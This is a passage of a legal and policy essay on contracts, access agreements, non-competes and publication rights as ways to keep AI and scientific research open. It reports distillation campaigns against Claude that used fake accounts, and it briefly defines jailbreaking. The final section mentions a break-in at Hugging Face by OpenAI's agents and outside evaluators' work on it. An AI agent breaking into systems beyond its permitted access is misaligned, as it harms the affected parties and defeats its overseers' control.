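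The result gives the lab a reason to let academic researchers use its method without conditions. A duty to publish improvements, like DuPont's claim on future products, is a demand on other people's later work, although it would benefit the public rather than the patent owner. University groups mostly publish anyway, so the lab would gain little by imposing the duty on them and might deter some from using the method.

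## Access agreements and pledges: contracts that try to keep shared work open

A lab can make a contract without having a patent or copyright. To patent its method, it has to persuade an examiner, and it may have no copyright in its model weights. But if it has the only copy of the weights or a dataset, it can refuse to share them until the other side promises something in return. A court may then enforce that promise even though nobody owns what was shared.

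The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a price-comparison website and collected flight data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned this. The court assumed that Ryanair's database had no copyright or other special protection. EU database law therefore did not limit what Ryanair could demand by contract, though national law still might. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) cites the case as evidence that a contract can close off material that copyright leaves free. The outcome is a little odd, because only the owner of a protected database has to respect certain rights of its users.

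American courts mostly ask whether the user agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that a federal appeals court recently sorted online terms by how people accept them. A "click-wrap" agreement, which users must click to accept, binds them, while terms merely posted on a website do not. A notice beside the sign-in button saying that use is subject to terms falls somewhere in between.

AI companies can easily meet this standard if they want to. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied 86 AI tools and found that all of them had terms attached. The great majority of these terms let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time. A lab that wanted other companies to build on its work under an access agreement would probably have to give up that power, since few would invest in something whose terms might soon change.

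The main weakness of a contract is that it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, which Henderson and Lemley note are regularly re-uploaded with the licence terms altered or missing. A developer can try to prevent this by making each user promise to share the work only with people who have accepted the same terms, an approach geneticists tried in the early 2000s.

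### HapMap's click-wrap licence

The International HapMap Project, which began in October 2002, aimed to map the common patterns of human genetic variation so that researchers could find genes that affect disease. It cost $130 million and involved scientists and funders from six countries. Using DNA samples from 270 people, the scientists recorded each person's genotypes, the variants they carried at many points in their DNA. From these the scientists could work out haplotypes, which are sets of nearby variants that people tend to inherit together.

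The International HapMap Consortium wanted to release its data as it went along, as the Human Genome Project had done under the Bermuda Principles. *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004), a press release from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes the consortium's worry that an outside group could combine the free genotypes with its own data and patent the haplotypes it found. The group could then use the patent to stop other researchers from using the HapMap data freely. Some people called this form of enclosure "parasitic patenting".

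The consortium used a contract because genotypes are facts about nature, which copyright doesn't protect. Anyone who wanted to download the individual genotypes first had to click to accept a free licence. By accepting, they promised not to prevent others from using the genotype data, and to share it only with people who had accepted the same licence.

The restriction on sharing was meant to keep the data from people who had not agreed to the licence, but it also kept the data out of the public databases that geneticists normally used. The Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004) explains that the major public databases accept only data with no conditions on use. Ensembl, a widely used website for browsing genomes, therefore couldn't include the HapMap genotypes alongside its other data on the same genes. Francis Collins, then director of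 NHGRI, thought the licence was "quite non-restrictive" and had let most researchers use the data as they wished, but he also called the exclusion from public databases an unavoidable consequence of it.

The consortium had meant the licence to be temporary and dropped it on 10 December 2004. By then it had publicly released data on about one million SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, and the company Perlegen Sciences had released genotypes for about 1.6 million. Methods of analysis had also improved. The consortium concluded that anyone could now readily work out the haplotypes from the genotypes, so the patterns were clear enough to count as prior art and deriving them would be too obvious to patent. It was confident enough in this opinion to give up the contract without a court ruling.

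In the end, publishing a lot of data quickly gave the same protection as the licence, without keeping data out of the databases. The lab in the running example is in a similar position because its paper already prevents others from patenting the method it describes.

HapMap's terms also required much less than a lab would want from a rival that doesn't publish. A drug company could have used the genotypes in-house for years and published nothing without breaking either of its promises.

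### The seed pledge

Plant breeders had a similar worry about patents, and some hoped copyleft could solve it. In May 2012, twenty people, including academics, breeders, farmers and seed sellers, met in Minneapolis and founded the Open Source Seed Initiative. They wanted a licence that let anyone use a variety and breed from it, provided they left the results open to others.

The Open Source Seed Initiative spent nearly two years working on a licence for seed. Kloppenburg (2014), in *The unexpected outcome of the Open Source Seed Initiative's licensing debate*, reports that the group found it could write a legally sound licence, but that the legal requirements were so complex that people were unlikely to pass the licence on with the seed. This is harder with seed than with software, because anyone who copies a software folder also gets the licence file in it, while a gardener who gives saved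 tomato seed to a neighbour would have to put the legal text in the envelope. Many allied organisations, mostly in poorer countries, also objected on principle to using the legal tools of the system they were fighting.

In February 2014 the founders replaced the licence with a short pledge, which they printed on every packet. By opening the packet, growers promised not to restrict others' use of the seeds or their derivatives "by patents, licenses, or any other means", and to include the pledge whenever they passed seed on. The seed pledge is closer to an access agreement than Tesla's and Google's patent pledges are, because the person receiving the seed makes the promise, whereas Tesla and Google made promises about patents they owned.

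Kloppenburg wrote in 2014 that the pledge was "likely not legally binding", but he thought it was easy to pass on and good for teaching and outreach. The licence, by contrast, had been pulling the group towards policing and bureaucracy. The Open Source Seed Initiative's later *Origins and Orientation* states that the pledge has "both moral and legal force", but gives no legal argument.

The later claim has some chance in court. Some American courts have enforced "shrink-wrap" licences, whose terms come inside the box and which buyers accept by using the product. A court could treat opening a seed packet similarly. But someone who gets the seed in an unmarked envelope has not accepted the terms. No court is known to have ruled on the pledge.

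The initiative received more than 300 orders from 14 countries soon after its first release in April 2014. After three years it listed over 350 varieties from 38 breeders, and 51 seed companies sold them. Breeders can still earn money, for instance by signing a contract with a seed company to share the income from a variety, as long as no restriction reaches the company's customers or other breeders.

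These numbers show that quite a few breeders and seed companies will make a promise they already believe in, especially when it helps them sell. The initiative compares its market to the one for fair-trade goods. But a partner company only has to sell one pledged variety and can do as it likes with its other varieties. A company that makes its money from patented seed can avoid pledged varieties, much as some companies avoid GPL code. The adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the pledge would restrain anyone who wanted to break it. A German organisation, AGRECOL, still thought a binding licence was worth having and released a tomato under one in 2017.

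### GISAID's access agreement

GISAID, a database of virus genomes, has had an access agreement since 2008. The database started with influenza, when some governments had become reluctant to share. Indonesia had stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's network, objecting that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. Scientists also feared that better-equipped groups abroad would publish analyses of their data first.

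GISAID's terms address these fears. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and make an effort to collaborate with them. They also promise not to pass the sequences on to people who haven't signed up. HapMap restricted sharing in the same way, but GISAID's restriction mainly protects the people who contribute the data.

GISAID's access terms seem to have encouraged sharing. Laboratories around the world deposited more than 15 million coronavirus genomes in the database in a little over three years. Some laboratories might have withheld their data without those terms, although nobody knows how many.

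Researchers can't publish GISAID's sequences along with their papers or copy them into unrestricted archives such as GenBank. HapMap eventually refused to accept the same limits on its own data. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes into unrestricted archives as well.

An access agreement also needs someone to decide who has broken it, and whoever decides can shut out researchers during a serious scientific dispute. In March 2023 an international group of scientists found sequences on GISAID that Chinese researchers had collected at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and published an analysis bearing on the origin of Covid-19. GISAID suspended their accounts, saying they had breached its terms by publishing ahead of the Chinese team. The scientists said they had offered to collaborate, and GISAID later restored their access.

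GISAID could discipline its users without going to court because they need continued access to new sequences. A lab that releases one set of weights has no such leverage over a rival that has already downloaded them. To gain it, the lab would need to keep producing work that rivals want. It could, for example, offer each new method early to companies that publish their own, but a rival that believed it was ahead would have little reason to join.

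### Bans on training rival models

AI companies mostly use access agreements to restrict reuse rather than to keep work open. The terms of most closed models forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Henderson and Lemley point out that several companies do this while disclaiming ownership of the outputs or even assigning them to the user. A customer may therefore own the text but have agreed not to train a competing model on it.

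Such a term works much like a non-compete clause, which stops a former employee from joining a rival, except that it stops a customer from competing. The ban also directly affects open publication, because distillation is a common way to build small models, many of them open. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. A university group that publishes a model trained on a commercial model's answers may be breaking the terms it accepted.

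Courts have been wary of similar terms. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software licence barred the customer from developing competing programs for 99 years. The appeals court held that this was copyright misuse and refused to enforce the copyright. That doctrine may not apply to an AI company that sues only for breach of contract, but competition law might. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but Henderson and Lemley observe that courts are much more suspicious when it deals on the condition that the other side doesn't compete.

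It is less clear whether training on a model's outputs counts as reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Trade-secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, but courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid it.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, both a ban on training rival models and a duty to publish would have to survive pre-emption, the defence Vizio tried against the Software Freedom Conservancy. The Copyright Act expressly pre-empts state-law rights, which can include contractual ones, if they are equivalent to a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. Most courts look for an "extra element" in the claim, as the federal judge did in that case, and ask whether it changes the nature of the claim.

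The case most favourable to contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling listings from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold them on CD-ROM at a low price to consumers and a higher price to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, whose licence barred commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The appeals court enforced the licence even though the listings probably had no copyright. It reasoned that a copyright is a right against everyone, while a contract affects only the parties to it. The judge wrote that someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence.

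Many courts follow *ProCD*, and in those courts the agreement itself is nearly always enough of an extra element to avoid copyright preemption. But under this reasoning, the contract survives only because it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. A lab that relies on *ProCD* therefore can't also expect its terms to bind everyone who obtains the weights.

The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It didn't own the lyrics, but its terms of service forbade copying the transcriptions. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in some songs, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Google had got the lyrics through another company. Genius lost despite this strong evidence, because the court held that Genius's contract claim was an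 attempt to control copying and derivative use, which copyright law governs.

Henderson and Lemley think this case is almost exactly like distillation. The AI company doesn't own the outputs, just as Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it wants to use a contract to control what people make from the outputs. They expect the Second Circuit to reject such a claim. The Sixth Circuit has also moved away from *ProCD*, and perhaps the Ninth has too. The Ninth matters most for AI because it covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

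*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) goes further. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X sued for breach of its terms, among other things. Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, asked whether enforcing the terms would interfere with what Congress meant copyright law to achieve. A claim can fail on this ground, called conflict pre-emption, even if it contains an extra element.

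Alsup wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system", and he found three conflicts between X's terms and copyright law. X's users had given it a licence to show their posts but no right to stop others from copying them. The terms would have prevented Bright Data from arguing fair use. They would also have restricted the copying of material that copyright leaves free, such as usernames and like counts.

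A ban on training rival models looks weak by the same test. AI companies argue in court that fair use lets them train on other people's work, then use their terms to stop competitors from relying on the same argument. But Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges, and many may prefer *ProCD*. A state couldn't easily make such terms enforceable by passing a law. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), an appeals court held that federal law pre-empted a Louisiana statute that enforced bans on decompiling software.

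### Would a duty to publish stand?

Suppose the lab reverses the usual term and lets anyone who clicks to download its weights use them in any way, including to compete with the lab. In return, they must publish any improvements within a year.

Such a term would probably hold up better in court than a ban on training rivals. It keeps nobody out of the market, so the objection in *Lasercomb* mostly doesn't apply, as long as the lab demands only improvements to its own work. It also requires people to publish, which a copyright holder has no right to make them do, despite having the right to stop them from publishing. The federal judge in the Vizio case relied on much the same point.

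A duty to publish also resembles a promise to pay, with research in place of money. Henderson and Lemley report that promises to pay usually survive express pre-emption, though perhaps not in the Second Circuit when the customer pays to copy uncopyrighted material.

It could matter a good deal whether a requirement to publish is worded as a condition or a promise. Open-source developers do better with a condition, because breaking it can be copyright infringement, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. But if nobody owns copyright in the weights, there is no infringement claim, and a term such as "you may copy this only if you publish" looks like the control over copying that defeated Genius's contract claim. The lab would probably be safer with a separate promise to publish.

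HapMap and GISAID let users share data only with people who had accepted the same terms. A similar rule for model weights is harder to defend, because it restricts distribution, which is one of the rights copyright reserves to owners. The table compares four possible terms. The entries on competing models and payment largely follow Henderson and Lemley, and the others extend their reasoning to the lab's terms.

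| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit, after *Genius* | Judge Alsup's approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not train a competing model on the outputs | May stand | Probably pre-empted | Probably pre-empted |
| Pay for commercial use | Very likely stands | Uncertain | Uncertain, as X's wish for payment counted against it |
| Publish your improvements | Probably stands | Uncertain, but better as a separate promise | Uncertain, but better if negotiated |
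| Share the work only with people who accept these terms | Probably stands | At risk | At risk |

Alsup was concerned about standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and his ruling did not extend to contracts that two sophisticated parties negotiate. The lab could therefore sign individual agreements with the few companies able to make much use of its method. It would know who had promised what, and could specify which results they have to publish and when.

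Companies that sign agreements like that sometimes still go to court over what the data may be used for. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a case in which Fastcase had licensed data to Alexi, which uses AI models to write legal research memos. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other claims. Alexi replied that its use of the data was consistent with the agreement and with how the two companies had behaved under it. In December 2025 it asked the court to restore its access while the case went on.

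A negotiated agreement works only if the rival wants to sign it. The silent rival has read the paper and doesn't need to.

### Strangers and damages

If the lab shows its paper only to people who accept its terms, it may be able to bind every reader, but it is no longer publishing openly. Making readers promise secrecy might also preserve a trade secret that the lab could enforce against some outsiders, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping the work open. An access agreement therefore suits things the lab can hold back while still publishing its paper, chiefly weights and data.

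Even access agreements can fail to keep shared work open, because someone who accepted the terms may upload the weights elsewhere or sell a service built on them to people who never saw the terms. Henderson and Lemley explain that the developer may have a claim against that first user, and may also have one for acting together with somebody else to break the agreement. But the first user could be a student with no money, and the developer usually can't enforce the terms against the company that ends up with the weights. Courts have sometimes allowed restrictions to bind later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but they generally dislike restrictions on the later use of things the plaintiff doesn't own.

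Some users take material straight from the source without ever agreeing to its terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), which is separate from the X case, Meta accused Bright Data of breaking its terms by collecting data from Facebook and Instagram. The judge ruled for Bright Data because the terms didn't cover viewing public pages without logging in.

Even if the lab catches someone who agreed to the terms and broke them, it has to show how the breach harmed it. X couldn't show that it was harmed when somebody copied posts it didn't own. A lab that gives its weights away has lost only the chance to read a paper the rival never wrote, which is hard to value in money.

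The lab could write into the agreement a sum that the rival would owe for breaking it. American courts generally accept this if the real loss is hard to measure and the sum is a reasonable estimate, but they refuse to enforce a penalty. The lab could also ask a judge to order publication, as the Software Freedom Conservancy is doing in the Vizio case. Judges are usually reluctant to order more than money for a broken contract, and the lab would first have to prove that the rival had improvements to publish.

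### The distillation disputes of 2026

By 2025 some model makers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms of use, but none was known to have sued. Henderson and Lemley suspected that the companies had good reason not to sue. An AI company that has itself scraped the web, possibly against other sites' terms, would make an unsympathetic plaintiff. If it lost, it might also strengthen the pre-emption doctrine against every later claim of the same kind. It might not want to win either, because website owners could use the precedent to stop it from scraping.

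Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs in 2026 seemed a good test of this. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by training on the outputs of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In September, it accused Chinese labs of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026).

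None of this appears to have led to a lawsuit for breach of the terms. In July Sokhansanj reviewed the legal options and thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, was more promising than a contract claim. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms generally isn't enough to violate that law, but getting around a block with false accounts or somebody else's credentials might be. On this view, the labs' best case depends on how the accounts gained access, and the promise not to train a rival model adds little. Sokhansanj also mentions a lawsuit over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) as theft of a trade secret, which settled before a court ruled on the merits.

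Contract claims against Chinese labs would be especially hard to win. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that the company suing would have to prove who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. Fake accounts and intermediaries make each of these hard to prove, and the defendants are abroad. The lack of such lawsuits therefore doesn't show that an American lab would lose a contract claim against an American rival.

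OpenAI might find it easier to enforce its terms against US companies. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive that Musk's AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". If xAI accepted OpenAI's terms, that admission would establish much of what is usually hard to prove. The remaining questions would be whether the ban on distillation is enforceable and how much the breach cost OpenAI.

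The American government has responded with measures that don't depend on the contracts. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on large-scale distillation, and a House committee approved a bill that would allow sanctions. Sokhansanj favours helping labs detect fake accounts and share information about them, but opposes treating a model's outputs as the lab's property. He notes that the labs themselves have benefited from open-source software and published research.

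Henderson and Lemley would prefer that courts not enforce most of these terms, because the terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. Labs that want to require publication would then lose one way to do so. But if courts enforced a click-wrap duty to publish, they would find it harder to refuse to enforce a click-wrap ban on training rival models, and far more people now agree to such bans than to duties to publish. Someone who cares about open publication could reasonably prefer that courts enforce neither.

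## Employment contracts: secrecy clauses, non-competes and a right to publish

The lab can't make the silent rival sign anything, but the rival's engineers have already signed employment contracts, which almost certainly forbid them to reveal what they did with the lab's method. Only those engineers know what there is to publish. Licences and access agreements give the lab no control over discoveries that nobody outside the rival has seen, but an employment contract that let the engineers publish could make those discoveries public.

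Companies routinely use employment contracts to keep research secret, and courts enforce them. A contract could also promise researchers the right to publish. Such a promise would be lawful but harder to enforce, and the company and the researcher could agree to drop it at any time.

### How secrecy follows a researcher to the next job

Suppose an engineer at the rival has improved the lab's method and wants to leave for a competitor. Trade-secret law applies even if the contract doesn't mention it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the rival can sue in US federal court if the engineer takes a secret with them, and if the theft was wilful, the judge can award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount. But the rival has to identify a particular secret and show that somebody improperly took, disclosed or used it, or was about to.

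An engineer who signs a non-disclosure agreement promises not to reveal whatever the contract defines as confidential, which may include information that would not qualify as a trade secret. The agreement also helps the company prove that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. The employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work, so an engineer who posts an internal report online may infringe copyright as well as breach the agreement.

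Unlike the restrictions above, a non-compete clause stops the engineer from working for a competitor for a set time, so the employer doesn't have to find out whether anyone used a secret. In a fast-moving field, much of what the engineer knows may be out of date by the time the clause expires.

Employees may always take their general skill and experience with them. In *Faccenda Chicken v. Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and set up a competing business with several of its staff. The company sued them for using what they knew about its customers, routes and prices. The English Court of Appeal ruled against the company because an employee who has left must keep trade secrets but may use ordinary confidential knowledge that has become part of the job.

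The line between an engineer's general skill and a former employer's trade secrets is hard to draw in AI research. Recognising when a training run is going wrong is a skill, but the exact settings of the former employer's best run may be a secret, even if the engineer only remembers them. Knowledge of failed experiments is even harder to classify. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most American states base their law, can protect costly research proving that a process does not work, according to its drafters. Yet nobody can expect an engineer who changes jobs to repeat an experiment that she knows failed.

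Judges also check whether a secrecy clause works as a non-compete. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former employee from ever trading securities again. Some courts elsewhere have stopped people from taking a job because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets in it. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), for example, an appeals court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a post at Quaker Oats for about five months. California's courts reject that approach, and the federal statute does not let a judge restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know.

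Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Hiring a competitor's knowledgeable staff is legal in itself, and xAI had written a good deal about what departing employees had done but too little about any misconduct by OpenAI.

### Where employers can forbid a new job

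California has refused to enforce almost all employee non-competes since 1872. Its Supreme Court confirmed in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even a narrow restriction on practising one's profession is void. Since 2024, state law has also declared these clauses void wherever the employee signed them, although courts in other states may not agree. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, as long as they don't take OpenAI's files with them.

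No federal rule extends this to the rest of the United States. The Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a Texas judge set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the Commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. The Commission can still challenge individual employers. State laws have diverged, and since July 2025 Florida has allowed non-competes of up to four years for some well-paid employees.

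English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. In November 2025 the British government published a paper on possible reforms, including a cap on the length of these clauses and an outright ban, and it took responses until February 2026. Because the law in California is different, staff at the same company can face different restrictions depending on where they work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British researchers to non-competes of up to a year and kept paying them during that time.

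### What spreads when people change jobs

If companies can't stop their staff from joining competitors, some knowledge will spread without anyone publishing it. Ronald Gilson (1999), a law professor, argued this in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*. Silicon Valley and the Route 128 area around Boston had both been leading centres of electronics, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was well ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studied both regions, had attributed this largely to a more open business culture. Gilson thought the law had helped create that culture, because Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not.

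Gilson describes a collective action problem. Each employer would like to keep its own staff and still hire everyone else's. All of them may do better if people move freely, but no single employer gains by letting its own staff go. California's ban on non-competes took that choice away from employers. AI labs face the same problem over publishing.

The later behaviour of Californian employers fits this account. The US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others of agreeing not to recruit each other's employees, and those four paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a class action over the agreements. The companies could not use non-competes, so they had apparently looked for a substitute.

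In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of Gilson's argument. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households that since 1994 has asked people whether they still work for the same employer as the month before. They compared how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employer in computer clusters around the country between 1994 and 2001. About 2.4% of the men changed employer in an average month, and living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by about 0.8 percentage points.

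Men in California's other computer clusters changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, so the cause of the Valley's high mobility was probably not unique to the Valley. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. This is evidence against Californians simply being more inclined to change jobs, but it also suggests that a ban on non-competes doesn't raise mobility in every industry.

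The study compares California with Massachusetts, which differ in more than their contract law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) addresses this problem by examining a change in one state's law. Michigan banned non-competes until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming competition law. The paper uses patent records to follow inventors between employers, and compares Michigan with states that kept their bans. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. It fell more for specialists in narrow technical fields, a group that includes most AI researchers.

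Mobility is only a step towards the spread of knowledge. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) studied how enforcing non-competes affects innovation, using every change in state law on their enforceability between 1991 and 2014. After an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement, the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16% to 19% over the next ten years.

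Some evidence favours non-competes. A company that fears losing its people may invest less in research, and Raffaele Conti (2014) found that companies took on riskier research projects where non-competes were easier to enforce. Johnson and colleagues also found that listed companies invested more but innovated less under stricter enforcement.

I would expect weak non-competes to help a field's companies learn from each other. Whether they help anyone else is much less clear.

 

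None of these studies measured whether companies published more. An engineer who leaves the rival usually takes know-how to another large company that can afford to hire engineers, not to a university group. The effect on publishing could be positive or negative. If departing staff will take a secret elsewhere within a year, a company loses less by publishing it. But a company that can't keep its staff may also tell each of them less.

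### Criticism, whistleblowing and the DeepMind clause

Secrecy law makes exceptions for employees who report wrongdoing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A California statute in force since January 2026 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at the largest AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. No contract can remove that protection.

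These laws protect reports to particular people, and neither gives a researcher a general right to publish. British law can also protect disclosure to the public, but under stricter conditions than a report to the employer or a regulator. A better training method is not wrongdoing, so none of these laws would help the rival's engineers publish theirs.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even criticism that reveals nothing secret. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some of Google DeepMind's London staff had contracts with non-disparagement clauses that lasted for life. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

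Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October over Google's military work and publicly criticised the company despite the clause. Staff then began checking their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Liguori had been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026) that "being sued by Google is different".

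Google told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees, and it removed the lifetime restriction from new hires' contracts. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Employees want Google to change existing contracts too. One of them said that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people", a remark also reported in Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

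There is evidence that contract terms can influence workers even when they are unenforceable. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara (2020) surveyed about 11,500 American workers for *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*. People with non-competes changed employers less often even in states that don't enforce them, and many gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. People who sign such clauses may also differ in other ways, but the reasons they gave suggest that the contract itself affected their decisions.

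Google's assurance is also weaker than an amended contract, because Google could perhaps withdraw it for future statements, much as the High Court let Moderna withdraw its patent pledge. An English court might well still hold Google to it for anything former employees had said while relying on it. OpenAI went further in 2024, when a similar dispute led it to write to former employees and release most of them from their non-disparagement terms.

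For open publication, a non-disparagement clause matters most when research makes the company look bad. A former DeepMind researcher who tested Gemini using only public access and published a paper on its failures would reveal no trade secret, but might still break a promise not to criticise Google.

### Drafting a right to publish

Removing such a clause would let researchers speak about what is already public. They would still need the company's permission to publish what they discovered at work, and could ask for it in advance.

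Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, discussed corporate researchers' freedom to publish in a letter to the AI community, *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*. The letter was prompted by Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that it needed two weeks to review such papers and had received this one a day before the deadline. Ng asks whether researchers should be free to release anything that isn't confidential or whether the company should have the final say, as was already the practice in many companies. He doesn't choose between these options, but he firmly recommends that both sides agree on expectations beforehand, so that nobody spends months on a paper before learning that it can't be published. He also hopes that the community will agree on a fair set of rules.

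A clause that did this might have the following terms.

1. Researchers may publish results they contributed to, including the method and enough code to reproduce it. The company keeps its training data and model weights.
2. They send the company a draft, and it has 30 days to respond. It may take another 60 days, once, to file a patent application.
3. The company may object only on listed grounds, such as personal data, another company's secrets or a security flaw that nobody has fixed. It must mark the passages concerned, and it can't object to the conclusions.
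4. If the company doesn't respond in time, the researchers have its permission to publish. That permission covers both copyright and the non-disclosure agreement.
5. If the two sides disagree about a passage, an independent referee decides within three weeks.
6. The company may not dismiss or penalise anyone for using the clause, and the right continues after a researcher leaves.

The fourth term matters most because it prevents a company from blocking a paper by never finishing the review. The researcher can publish without first going to court to get an answer, and can use the clause as a defence if the company sues.

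The list of exceptions will cause the most argument. If the company can object to anything of commercial value, the clause won't protect publication of the rival's improved training method, which is valuable because competitors lack it. But few companies would sign a contract that ruled out commercial objections. A time limit on delays may be the best compromise. A contract could allow a delay like DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on sensitive papers, but guarantee release on the day it ended.

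Universities have long negotiated terms like these with companies that pay for research. A common arrangement gives the sponsor a month or two to check the paper for its own confidential information and to file for patents, but does not let it block publication. By contrast, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract that required the sponsor, Boots, to consent in writing before she could publish. Dong's study found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as Boots' brand. The company threatened to sue, and Dong withdrew the paper in early 1995, shortly before it was due to appear. It came out in 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story.

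### What evaluators are asking for

Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent the autumn of 2026 negotiating over much the same terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes the research nonprofit METR, responded with a letter of conditions. The coalition asked for employee-level access, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

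In private, the two companies wanted more control than they had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were worried about trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). They particularly feared that evaluators working inside one lab could carry what they learned to another. One proposal would have lab employees watch the evaluators work. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at a second at the same time, which amounts to a short non-compete.

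In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) summarises the report that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed three days later. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knows decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say so when the cuts are large.

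METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had already worked under terms like OpenAI's. They investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and spent six days at the company over three visits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. They said that nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing apart from the exclusions they had marked.

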